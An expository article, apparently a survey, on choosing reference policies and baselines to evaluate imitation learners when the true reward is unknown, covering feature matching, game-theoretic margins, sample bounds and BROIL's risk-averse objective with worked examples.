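# Baselines for evaluating imitation learning when the true reward is unknown

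## Why an imitator needs a reference policy

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from examples of a demonstrator's behavior. The demonstrator may be a person driving a car or playing a video game, or another program. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes imitation learning as learning a policy from observed behavior without complete knowledge of the reward function, the rule that would score how well the behavior serves its purpose. This is useful for tasks like driving, where it is easier to record a good driver than to write a rule that scores good driving. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) lists autonomous driving, healthcare and motion planning among the applications.

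In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error against a numerical reward, and the same reward can be used to grade the finished program. An imitator comes without a known reward, so evaluators compare it with another way of behaving, called a reference policy or baseline. They have chosen very different baselines. A few definitions explain why evaluators need a baseline and which ones they can compute.

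### States, policies and returns

Researchers usually state the problem as a Markov decision process. At each step, an agent in some state chooses an action, collects a reward that depends on the state and the action, and moves to a next state with probabilities that also depend only on those two things. A full description lists the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the probability of starting in each state, the reward function, and a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now counts as 0.9³, or about 0.73. An imitator starts with everything in this description except the reward function, so it knows how the world works but not what is worth doing.

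A policy gives, for each state, the probability of taking each action. Its return under a reward function is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects, and an optimal policy is one whose return no other policy exceeds. Written out, the return is a sum over time steps t, and within each step a sum over pairs of a state s and an action a:

return = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ P(state s and action a at step t) × R(s, a)

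The reward R(s, a) does not depend on t, so one can swap the two sums and pull it out:

return = Σₛ,ₐ occupancy(s, a) × R(s, a), where occupancy(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(state s and action a at step t)

The occupancy of a state-action pair measures how often, with discounting, a policy takes that action in that state. Suppose a delivery robot waits at its dock with probability 1 at step 0, 0.5 at step 2, and 0 at every other step. With γ = 0.9, the pair "at the dock, wait" has an occupancy of 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 1.405. If waiting at the dock has a reward of 2, the pair contributes 2 × 1.405 = 2.81 to the robot's return.

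Return is therefore linear in the reward. Doubling every reward doubles every policy's return, and a policy's return under the sum of two reward functions is the sum of its returns under each. The occupancy doesn't depend on the reward, so someone who has measured it once can compute the policy's return under any reward function proposed later. This makes it possible to judge one imitator under many rewards. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the geometry. The occupancies of all possible policies form a convex solid with flat faces, whose corners are the occupancies of deterministic policies (those that never randomize). An optimal policy is one whose occupancy lies farthest in the direction of the reward. Some corner always attains this maximum, so at least one optimal policy is deterministic.

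The smallest problem that shows the difficulties has one state and one step. The agent chooses left, right or safe, and the episode ends. There are two candidate reward functions:

| | left | right | safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Reward B | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

With a single step, the occupancy of an action is the probability of choosing it. The optimal value is 1 under either reward. The random policy, which picks each action with probability one third, earns (1 + 0 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.533 under A and (0 + 1 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.533 under B. So an evaluator knows the optimal value and the random policy's value without knowing which reward is the true one or which action earns the 1.

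### What demonstrations leave open

Whether a large number of demonstrations is sufficient depends on what the learner tries to extract from them. In behavioral cloning, the learner fits a policy directly to the recorded pairs of states and actions, as one fits any classifier, without modeling rewards. In inverse reinforcement learning, it first infers a reward function that would explain the behavior and then plans with it. Inferring the reward is useful because, as Lazzati and Metelli explain, the learner often has to act in an environment whose dynamics or constraints differ from the demonstrator's, where copying the old behavior can fail. For example, people may give demonstrations in a simulator for a robot that works in a building.

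Inferring a reward requires an assumption about how the demonstrator's behavior depends on it. The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator is optimal. Under that assumption, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) defines the feasible set as every reward function for which the demonstrator's occupancy has at least as high a return as any other attainable occupancy. Since return is linear in the reward, each of these comparisons is a linear inequality on the reward. Together, the inequalities rule out some reward functions but leave many feasible.

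If the demonstrator always goes left when facing the three actions above, we can rule out reward B. The behavior is still consistent with reward A, with A multiplied by ten, and with a reward that gives 1 for left, 0.99 for right and −50 for safe. It is also consistent with a reward that gives every action the same value, because every policy is then optimal, including the demonstrator's. Kim and colleagues call such rewards degenerate and point out that a solver given only these inequalities may return one of them.

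Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace the observation that many rewards can explain the same behavior to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell. Two years later, Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and proposed choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. This method picks one reward from the feasible set but provides no evidence that the demonstrator had that reward in mind.

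More data of the same kind does not help. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what stays undetermined even after infinitely many demonstrations, for several models of the demonstrator. They found that a demonstrator who makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward than a perfect one. Suppose the demonstrator picks actions with probability proportional to exp(β × reward), with β = 5. Under reward A, this person goes left e² times as often as safe, or about 7.4 times. Someone who knows β can use that ratio to calculate the gap of 0.4 between the two rewards, which a demonstrator who always goes left would never have revealed. The level of the rewards still can't be determined, since rewards of 101 and 100.6 would produce the same ratio. If β is unknown, the scale can't be determined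 either, because doubling the rewards and halving β gives the same behavior. Skalse and colleagues add that human demonstrations rarely follow either the perfect model or the noisy one exactly.

Demonstrations also don't show what to do in states the demonstrator never visits. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a suite of small diagnostic tasks for imitation and reward learning, includes a task that isolates this problem. The environment is a tree with four leaves. The expert starts at the root and always walks to the best leaf, which lies on one branch. The learner starts on the other branch and can reach only the two leaves the expert never goes near, so no number of expert walks shows which of those two is better. The choice between left and right can be open for the same reason. If the demonstrator acted only where A and B favor the same behavior, the demonstrations fit both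 candidates, and the imitator reaches the fork with no evidence for choosing between them.

Skalse and colleagues argue that ambiguity about the reward is harmless when every reward consistent with the demonstrations leads to the same result in the intended use. This is usually the case when the use is to compute an optimal policy in the environment where the demonstrations took place. They also prove that it can fail in a new environment. If the reward may depend on the state an action leads to, the learned reward can take arbitrary average values at exactly the state-action pairs whose transition probabilities have changed. Cao and colleagues showed that observing behavior under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity for demonstrators who trade reward against randomness in a known way.

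Grading an imperfect imitator requires knowing more about the reward than computing an optimal policy does. Suppose an imitator copies the earlier demonstrator, who always goes left, but chooses safe one time in ten. This lowers its average reward by 0.04 under reward A and by 5.1 under the reward that assigns −50 to safe. Yet the demonstrations fit both rewards equally well, and the same action is best under both.

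### Why a raw return means nothing

Even two rewards that rank all policies the same way can give incompatible scores. If we multiply reward A by 10 and add 5, left gives 15, right 5 and safe 11. The ranking of policies doesn't change, but the optimal value rises from 1 to 15 and the random policy's value from 0.533 to 10.33. A return of 10 would be higher than any policy can achieve on the first scale and worse than random on the second. Reporting returns as percentages of the optimum doesn't fix this, since the random policy gets 53 percent on the first scale and 69 percent on the second.

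Return is linear in the reward, so multiplying the reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change which of two policies has the higher return. Multiplying the reward by k multiplies every policy's return by k. Adding c to the reward at every step adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ) to every policy's return. With γ = 0.9, one extra point per step raises all returns by 10.

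Ng, Harada and Russell described a wider family of harmless changes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Each change assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a whole trajectory, these additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which the policy cannot influence. Adding a constant c is the special case in which every state has the potential −c / (1 − γ). They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change outside this family and positive scaling can make a different policy optimal.

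Adding a constant to the reward is harmless only if every policy collects it for the same number of steps, which isn't the case when some policies can end an episode early. A state that ends the episode must have potential zero, so a constant potential is not allowed. Freire and colleagues built two tasks around this problem. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state and end the episode. The best policy stays as long as it can if the reward is +1 per step, and leaves at once if it is −1.

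They then tested three implementations of generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains the imitator to produce behavior that a classifier cannot distinguish from the expert's. Two matched the expert in the +1 task and did worse than random in the −1 task. The third succeeded only in the −1 task. A good score on either task alone would have reflected how the code happened to handle the end of an episode. The left/right/safe problem avoids this complication because every episode lasts exactly one step.

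Researchers often fix the scale by convention. Karwowski and colleagues rescale each reward so that the worst policy has a return of 0 and the best a return of 1. Rewards A and B already meet this condition. Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, which changes A to 0.625, 0 and 0.375 and lowers its optimal value to 0.625. Both conventions are reasonable, but a return of 0.6 on A would be mediocre under the first and close to optimal under the second.

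A policy's return has meaning only in comparison with another policy's return under the same reward. Subtracting one from the other removes the added constant, and dividing that difference by a second difference removes the multiplier. The subtraction gives the regret, which is the return of a reference policy minus the return of the judged policy. Regret still depends on the scale of the reward, which causes a problem when looking for the worst case. Lazzati and Metelli note that the feasible set is unbounded, so the largest regret over it can be infinite for any policy, because an unfavorable reward can be multiplied without limit. A worst-case method has to confine the rewards to a bounded region, for instance to values between −1 and 1, and they observe that it is not clear what bias that particular region introduces.

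### Hidden from the learner, or unknown to everyone

When researchers write that the true reward is unknown, they may mean only that the learner doesn't have access to it. VentureBeat's *BASALT Minecraft competition aims to advance reinforcement learning* describes the standard procedure as taking an existing reinforcement-learning benchmark, removing its rewards, training a system from human feedback, and then scoring the result with the original rewards. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for agents that learn from a teacher's preferences, also replaces the human teacher. Nobody has access to a real person's reward function, so it uses simulated teachers whose preferences follow from a known one and measures the agent's true return.

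An evaluator who knows the reward can compute nearly everything. They can get two of the references by running the demonstrator and the random policy and adding up their rewards, and they can find the optimal policy by planning, at least where the environment is small enough. Freire and colleagues used an exact planning algorithm in their discrete tasks and wrote the expert by hand in the others. They then reported returns on a scale where random is 0 and optimal is 1.

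In the other situation, no one has the reward. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) is a clear example. The organizers chose four tasks in the video game Minecraft for which they expected a reward function to be hard to write, and gave participants a short English description of each task along with human demonstrations. People who read the same descriptions judge the submitted agents. Without a reward, no one can compute a return, even for the demonstrator. Judges can still watch the demonstrator and the random policy and compare them with the imitator. They cannot include an optimal policy in the comparison, because a policy can only be optimal with respect to a reward.

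Theorists who work in this second situation usually add the assumption that the true reward belongs to some known class. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) do this in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*. In their driving example, the class might include rewards for keeping to the center of the lane and for obeying speed limits. They then look for the policy with the smallest worst-case gap to the demonstrator, meaning the gap under whichever reward in the class makes it largest. They also drop the common assumption that the learner can copy the demonstrator. A human driver understands hand gestures at an intersection that a car's sensors may miss, and more data will not close that part of the gap, so they add a second baseline, the best policy the learner can carry out.

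Given a list of candidate rewards, an evaluator can compute an optimal policy for each one without knowing the true reward. If the candidates have probabilities, the evaluator can also compute an optimal policy for their average. However, when the true reward is unknown, a policy has a score for each candidate rather than a single score. In the left/right/safe problem, an imitator that goes left has a return of 1 under A and 0 under B. Unless the evaluator knows which reward is true, someone has to decide how to judge the imitator from both returns.

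### The policies that serve as references

These are the policies against which researchers have measured imitators:

- The demonstrator is the person or policy whose behavior the learner observed.
- The set of possible demonstrators contains every policy that the demonstrator might have, given what the learner has seen.
- The random policy picks every available action with equal probability in every state.
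- The optimal policy for a given reward is the one with the highest return under it, so each candidate reward brings its own.
- The mean-reward policy is the single policy that is optimal for the average of the candidate rewards.
- The mixture over optimal policies draws one reward from the candidates and follows the policy optimal for it for the whole episode.
- The cloned policy is the product of behavioral cloning on the same demonstrations.
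- A trivial controller follows a fixed rule that ignores most of the situation, like a car that drives on without regard to the road.

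## The demonstrator as reference: doing at least as well under every reward

An imitator and a demonstrator each have a return under each candidate reward. An evaluator can therefore require the imitator to earn at least as much as the demonstrator, up to a small error, under every candidate. The evaluator can check this without knowing which candidate is the true reward.

### Matching the demonstrator's feature totals

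Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A feature is a number between 0 and 1 that describes a state. For a car, one feature might be 1 during a collision and 0 otherwise, and another might be 1 when the car is in the right lane. The designer can list the features that matter but doesn't know their weights. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1.

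The feature totals of a policy are the expected discounted sums of each feature over an episode. They condense the occupancy into one number per feature. Since return is linear in the reward, the learner's return differs from the demonstrator's by

Σᵢ wᵢ × (learner's total for feature i − demonstrator's total for feature i)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute value of this sum is at most the length of the weight vector times the straight-line distance between the two lists of totals. The length of the weight vector is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which is at most 1. So if the totals lie within ε of each other, the returns differ by at most ε. For example, if a learner has totals of (0.43, 0.36) and the demonstrator has totals of (0.40, 0.40), the distance between them is 0.05, so the learner's return is at most 0.05 below the demonstrator's under every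 permitted weighting.

To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng start from an arbitrary one. They compute the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, add an optimal policy for those weights to the collection, and repeat until the largest margin is at most ε. Then they mix the collected policies by drawing one at random before each episode and following it to the end. The mixture's feature totals are the weighted average of its members' totals, so suitable probabilities bring them close to the demonstrator's. The computed weights need not resemble the demonstrator's. If the true reward is not exactly a weighted sum of the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest difference between the reward and that sum.

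Abbeel and Ng tested this on a grid of 128 by 128 cells with a hidden reward, and reported each learner's return as a fraction of the demonstrator's. Their method came close to 1 after a few recorded trajectories. Of three simpler methods, one needed far more trajectories to come close, and the other two never did, because they used a single rule for each block of 16 by 16 cells and could not reproduce the demonstrator's behavior.

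Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator had no reward, so they compared feature totals directly. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" style of hitting as many cars as possible. The imitator copied this too, with a collision total of 0.133 against the driver's 0.117. Other features matched less closely. The nasty driver spent 47 percent of the time in the middle lane and the imitator 32 percent, so a reward that counted only time in the middle lane would put the imitator 0.15 behind. Abbeel and Ng selected this policy by inspection instead of mixing, so the bound above doesn't cover it.

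### A game against the reward

Syed and Schapire (2007) observe in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that a learner that matches the demonstrator's totals will do almost as well as the demonstrator, but "also almost as badly". They replace matching with a game in which the learner chooses a policy, possibly a mixture, and an adversary then chooses the weights that minimize the learner's margin over the demonstrator. The learner looks for the policy that maximizes this minimum margin.

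Syed and Schapire also assume that the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The designer knows that more of each feature is good, but not how good. With these weights, the learner's margin is a weighted average of its leads on the individual features, and the adversary minimizes the margin by putting all the weight on the feature with the smallest lead.

Suppose the demonstrator's totals are (0.4, 0.4) and the learner can choose between two policies, P and Q, or mix them:

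| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Smallest lead over the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| P | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| P with probability 2/3, otherwise Q | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.233 |

If the learner plays P with probability p, its lead is 0.5p − 0.1 on feature 1 and 0.5 − 0.4p on feature 2. The first lead grows with p and the second shrinks, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at p = 2/3. Both leads are then 0.233, so the learner beats the demonstrator by that amount whatever the weights.

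The adversary can hold the learner to the same margin. With weights of 4/9 and 5/9, P and Q both earn 0.633, so no mixture of them can beat the demonstrator by more than 0.233. The two sides reach the same number because, by von Neumann's minmax theorem, the order of moves doesn't affect the value of such a game. Syed and Schapire use the theorem to show that the guaranteed margin is never negative when the learner can use every policy the environment allows. If the adversary had to choose its weights first, the learner could respond with an optimal policy for those weights, which the demonstrator can't beat.

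A realistic problem has too many policies to list. Syed and Schapire's algorithm starts with equal weights, computes an optimal policy for them, and shifts weight toward the features on which that policy's lead is small. In the example, P is better under equal weights, earning 0.65 against 0.60 for Q. But P leads by only 0.1 on feature 2, so that feature gains weight until Q becomes the better policy. The algorithm returns a mixture that gives each round's policy equal probability, and over many rounds about two thirds of those policies are P. The number of rounds needed grows as log k, where k is the number of features, compared with k log k for matching.

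The left/right/safe problem fits the same scheme if we treat rewards A and B as the two features, so that the totals are (1, 0) for left, (0, 1) for right and (0.6, 0.6) for safe. If the demonstrator picks at random, safe scores 0.067 higher than the demonstrator's average under A, B and every weighted average of them. If the demonstrator always goes left, any other choice scores lower under A, so the learner must also go left to do at least as well under every reward, and its guaranteed margin is zero.

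### When the sign of a feature is unknown

The margin of 0.233 depends on knowing that neither feature is harmful. If feature 1 might be harmful, the adversary can give it a weight of −1, and the mixture of P and Q then does 0.233 worse than the demonstrator.

If a policy has a positive margin over the demonstrator under some weights, it has an equally large negative margin when the sign of every weight is reversed. So if both sets of weights are possible, the policy's smallest margin can't exceed zero. It equals zero only if the policy matches the demonstrator's totals exactly, because any difference makes the margin negative under some possible weights.

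Syed and Schapire reach the same result in their own framework by listing every feature with its negative. This forces the value of the game to zero, so their algorithm mimics the demonstrator, as Abbeel and Ng's does. They recommend listing both versions of a feature only when the designer is unsure whether it is good or bad.

The learner also can't guarantee zero if it is unable to reproduce the demonstrator's totals. When only P and Q are available and the weights can have either sign, the best guarantee is −0.233, achieved by the same two-thirds mixture as before.

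### How many demonstrations it takes

So far the demonstrator's totals have been exact, but a learner has to estimate them from recordings. Abbeel and Ng prove that

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

recorded trajectories are enough to come within ε of the demonstrator's return with probability 1 − δ, where k is again the number of features. The number of states doesn't appear. Halving the permitted error quadruples the requirement, which is in any case far above the single two-minute drive per style that they used themselves. The bound that Syed and Schapire prove has k only inside the logarithm, and they believe that their analysis would improve the earlier bound in the same way.

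In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) use no features and allow a separate unknown reward for every state and action at every step. They measure how far the learner's return falls below the demonstrator's. With S states, episodes of H steps and N demonstrations, behavioral cloning of a deterministic demonstrator falls short by at most S × H² / N, up to a constant factor. No algorithm can do better in the worst case, even if it can query the demonstrator during training.

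The square of H comes from errors that the learner can't undo. At each step, the learner has a roughly S/N chance of being in a state that no demonstration covers. If it then takes a wrong action and doesn't know how the environment responds, it may never return to the demonstrated states, and it loses the reward of all remaining steps. Summing these losses over the possible times of the first mistake gives a total that grows as H².

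A learner that knows the transition probabilities can plan a way back, and Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm for this case that loses at most about S × H^1.5 / N. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) later proved in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that the exponent of 1.5 is the best possible when there are three or more states. If episodes double in length, the learner needs 2.8 times as many demonstrations to keep the same total loss, instead of 4 times as many.

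These results hold for both good and bad demonstrators. A learner that knows the transition probabilities can benefit from assuming that the demonstrator is optimal. For environments with three states and a reward only at the last step, the 2021 paper gives an algorithm whose loss is of order 1/N regardless of the episode length H. Without assuming optimality, the loss has to grow with H.

The same paper connects imitation with evaluation. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and 1 − r is a possible reward whenever r is. Any policy's returns under r and 1 − r add up to H. By the same sign argument as before, a learner that falls at most ε short of the demonstrator under both rewards can't exceed the demonstrator by more than ε under either. The learner's return under any proposed reward is computable, so it can be used to estimate the demonstrator's return to within ε. Conversely, someone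 who can estimate the demonstrator's return to within ε for all rewards at once can construct an imitator that falls at most 2ε short of the demonstrator.

### A demonstrator the learner cannot copy

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues, whose second baseline is the best policy the learner can carry out, also bound the part of the gap that more demonstrations can't close. They consider a learner that knows the environment's dynamics and has a finite list of policies. Its loss relative to the demonstrator is at most the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of demonstrations. The second is 3/(1 − γ) times the distance from the demonstrator's distribution of time over states and actions to the closest one the learner can produce. With γ = 0.9 that factor is 30, so even a small mismatch can make the guarantee weak.

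The method behind this bound compares every pair of policies on the list, which is infeasible for neural networks. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also cite a lower bound showing that, without further assumptions, the number of queries a learner needs can grow exponentially with episode length, even if it can consult the demonstrator.

Changing the reference affects training as well as grading. To save time, some methods start the learner's practice episodes in states taken from the demonstrations. A humanoid robot learning to dunk a basketball might practice from a position near the rim. If the robot can't jump that high, this practice is wasted, and the robot would do better to learn a layup. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that practice should start from states that the best achievable policy would visit. Nobody knows that policy in advance, but recordings of a mediocre robot with the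 same body may cover the states it would visit better than recordings of an expert human player.

Other work also uses the best available reference, but for different problems. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) compares models that produce a sequence one token at a time, as language models do, with the best model in the class. Ordinary next-token training can do worse than that model by a factor that grows with the sequence's length, and the paper argues that any efficient algorithm is unlikely to do much better in the worst case.

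*Learning When to Stop* (2026) scores each available policy by the probability that it deviates from the demonstrator at any point in an episode. It calculates this probability in two environments with different dynamics and takes the larger value as the policy's score. The policy with the lowest score becomes the benchmark. This benchmark can be defined without a reward, but its score counts a harmless deviation as much as a fatal one.

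### A poor demonstrator sets a low bar

The standard objection to this reference is that it gives a learner credit for matching a bad demonstrator. Syed and Schapire tested this problem in a driving simulator whose three features were avoiding collisions, staying on the road, and speed. One demonstrator drove as fast as possible and ignored collisions, while the other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

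| | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Imitator that matches totals | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Imitator that plays the game | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Imitator that matches totals | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Imitator that plays the game | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game without a demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

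The game produced better driving than matching did, but the improvement didn't come from the demonstrations. A learner that has no demonstrator and maximizes its own worst-case return drives just like the imitator of the bad driver on these three measures. It needed only the information that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad. With the fast driver, the guaranteed margin can't be above zero, because no policy is faster and the adversary can put all the weight on speed. Collisions also fell by half, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that.

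Despite this objection, the demonstrator is useful as a reference because it is the only one guaranteed to be observed. The optimal policy for the true reward would set a higher standard, but computing it requires knowing that reward. The demonstrator's totals can be estimated from recordings, and the comparison is valid whichever reward is true. It therefore makes sense to treat the demonstrator as a minimum, though reaching it doesn't show that an imitator is good.

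### The best of several demonstrators

Recordings of several people make it possible to set a higher reference. One driver may be excellent on highways and another in towns, and someone who switched between them could do better than either. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020) propose such a reference in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*. For every state, it is the highest return that any one demonstrator would collect from there on.

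A policy that follows whichever demonstrator has the highest value in the current state does at least as well as this reference in every state. But if one demonstrator is best in every state, the policy just copies that demonstrator. Cheng and colleagues therefore prefer a policy that picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and reference value in the next state. This policy also does at least as well as the reference, and it can improve on a single demonstrator.

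All of this requires observed rewards. The learner acts for a while, hands control to one of the demonstrators, and records the rewards until the episode ends. Averages of these records show which demonstrator does best from each state. Now suppose the learner can't observe rewards, and one demonstrator always goes left while another always goes right. If reward A pays 1 only for going left and reward B pays 1 only for going right, the better demonstrator earns 1 under either reward, but no single policy earns 1 under both. A learner with one demonstrator can do as well as that person under every reward by copying their occupancy, but with two it has to know the reward to choose whom to copy.

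*Offline Imitation Learning from Multiple Baselines with Applications to Compiler Optimization* (Marinov, Agarwal and Trofin, 2024) needs less information but uses a weaker reference. For each starting situation, the reference is the demonstrator with the highest total reward over the whole episode, with no switching between demonstrators partway through. This requires only the total reward of each recording, which suits the compiler application. A compiler decides at each function call whether to insert the function's code there, and the size of the finished program is known only at the end. The method keeps the best recording for each starting situation and trains a policy to imitate these recordings. On two compiler datasets, repeating this over a few rounds produced smaller programs than a strong policy trained by reinforcement learning.

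A single total reward per recording can't support a reference that allows switching between demonstrators during an episode. Suppose an episode has two steps, with the same two actions available at each. One demonstrator plays the first action twice, the other plays the second action twice, and both earn 0.5. Playing the first action and then the second might earn 1 and the opposite order 0, or the reverse. The recordings fit both possibilities, so a learner that switches has to guess which order earns the 1.

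## Absolute return or margin over the demonstrator: a case where the reference changes the behavior

A worst-case guarantee gives as much weight to a reward that fits the demonstrations badly as to one that fits them well. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) argue in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that this makes a learner too cautious. Their method, BROIL, accounts for how probable each reward is and lets the designer choose how much weight to give improbable bad cases.

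BROIL can score a policy by its return or by its margin over the demonstrator. Both measures lead to the same policy if the learner maximizes only the average, but they can lead to different policies if it also guards against bad cases.

### Average performance and tail risk

BROIL starts from a reward posterior, the probability distribution over reward functions given the demonstrations. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning computes it by taking a prior and raising the probability of reward functions under which the demonstrator's actions were better than the alternatives. In practice the posterior is a long list of sampled reward functions, and a policy has one return under each.

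A learner that maximizes its average return over this list ignores how bad the worst cases are. Brown and colleagues give the example of a car, which should treat an unfamiliar object on the road as a hazard, whereas a vacuuming robot has less to lose from an unfamiliar floor pattern. A learner that considers only the worst possible reward is too cautious, and might never cross a patch of red flooring because it could be lava.

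BROIL measures the bad cases by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome over the worst few percent of the possible reward functions. A level α of 0.95 means the worst 5 percent, so with 2,000 equally likely samples, CVaR is the average of the 100 lowest outcomes. A related measure, value at risk, is the cutoff where this tail begins, so it doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes beyond the cutoff are. Finding the policy that maximizes value at risk is also computationally intractable in general.

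The learner maximizes a weighted sum of the average and the tail:

λ × average(ψ) + (1 − λ) × CVaR(ψ)

Here ψ is the chosen performance measure, either the policy's return or its return minus the demonstrator's under the same reward. The designer sets λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 only the average counts, which gives the mean-reward policy, and at λ = 0 only the tail counts.

The edge of the tail can fall inside the probability of a single candidate, so Brown and colleagues use a definition of CVaR that also works for short lists:

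CVaR(ψ) = the maximum over σ of [σ − average(max(0, σ − ψ)) / (1 − α)]

Suppose ψ is 1 or 0 with equal probability and α is 0.95. Setting σ = 0 gives 0, while σ = 0.1 gives 0.1 − 0.05/0.05 = −0.9. No σ gives a value above 0, so the CVaR is 0, the lower of the two outcomes.

Since return is linear in the occupancy, the learner can find the best policy by linear programming, with the occupancies and σ among the unknowns. Brown and colleagues report in *Supplementary Materials for Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) that, given the list of rewards, they solved a grid of 3,600 states in about two minutes on a laptop.

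A factory machine that passes through four stages of wear illustrates the effect of λ. At each stage, the agent either replaces parts or does nothing. Doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, especially when the machine is old. At λ = 1 the agent never replaces anything. At λ = 0 it always replaces parts in the last stage, and does so with some probability in the second and third.

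Randomizing this way can be strictly better than any fixed choice when the objective gives weight to the least favorable reward functions. In the left/right/safe problem without the safe option, left and right each earn 0 under one of the two rewards, but flipping a coin between them earns 0.5 on average under both.

### Left from habit

Now suppose all three actions are available, rewards A and B are equally likely, and the demonstrator always goes left out of habit. The behavior then provides no evidence for A, so the probabilities stay at one half each.

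| | left | right | safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return under A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Return under B | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Average return | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Lowest return | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Margin over the demonstrator under A | 0 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Margin over the demonstrator under B | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Average margin | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Lowest margin | 0 | −1 | −0.4 |

On average, safe is best by both measures. At α = 0.95, the worst 5 percent lies entirely within whichever reward is worse for the policy, so CVaR equals the lowest value. Safe is still best by return, at 0.6. By margin, left is best, with a margin of 0, because safe falls 0.4 short of the demonstrator if A is true. Mixing the actions doesn't help, because the demonstrator earns the maximum under A, so any probability of another action makes that margin negative.

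When BROIL optimizes return, it chooses safe for every λ. When it optimizes the margin over the demonstrator, safe scores 0.1λ − 0.4(1 − λ) = 0.5λ − 0.4, while left always scores 0. BROIL therefore chooses left until λ exceeds 0.8, even though safe is better on average.

### Why the demonstrator cancels in one case and not in the other

The average of a difference is the difference of the averages:

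average(return − demonstrator's return) = average(return) − average(demonstrator's return)

In the example, the last term is 0.5 whichever policy the learner considers, so subtracting it lowers every score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. Brown and colleagues point out that one can delete this term from the average part of the linear program, but it stays in the constraints that define the tail.

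CVaR doesn't split up this way because subtracting the demonstrator's return changes which reward functions belong to the tail. Left earns its lowest return, 0, under B, but the demonstrator also earns 0 there, so Left's margin is no worse than under A. Safe never has a low return, but A becomes its worst case because the demonstrator earns 1 there. The margin version therefore favors policies that do badly only where the demonstrator also does badly.

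For the same reason, a reference affects the choice only if its return differs between rewards. In the example, the random policy's return is the same under A and B, and so is the optimal value. If we subtract either one, the safe policy is still the best choice, both in the worst case and on average.

It also matters whether the CVaR is taken before or after the subtraction. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines regret by computing the CVaR of every option and then subtracting the chosen option's CVaR from the best one. At any given moment the best CVaR is a single number, so it cancels again. If we did the same with the habitual demonstrator, safe would score 0.6 − 0 and left 0 − 0, and the learner would choose safe. Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, instead take the CVaR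 of the regret itself, as BROIL's margin version does, although they study reinforcement learning rather than imitation.

### What each measure takes for granted

Comparing absolute returns across rewards makes sense only if their zero points are comparable. Suppose we add 5 to what every action earns under B, a change that no demonstration could reveal. Left now earns 5 under B and safe earns 5.6, so A is the worst case for every action. Left has the highest return under A, so BROIL with absolute return and λ = 0 switches from safe to left. The margins don't change, because the demonstrator's return under B also rises by 5.

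Neither measure removes the problem of scale, because a reward with large values can dominate both the average and the tail. Brown and colleagues deal with this by convention, scaling every sampled vector of feature weights to length 1.

The margin relies on the demonstrator's behavior being an acceptable fallback. Brown and colleagues cite work in reinforcement learning that recommends such a comparison when a good baseline policy is available. In the example, there is no reason to think the demonstrator is good. Its habit gives the learner no information about the reward, yet still determines what a cautious learner does. Going left never does worse than the demonstrator, but if B is true it earns nothing, where safe would have earned 0.6.

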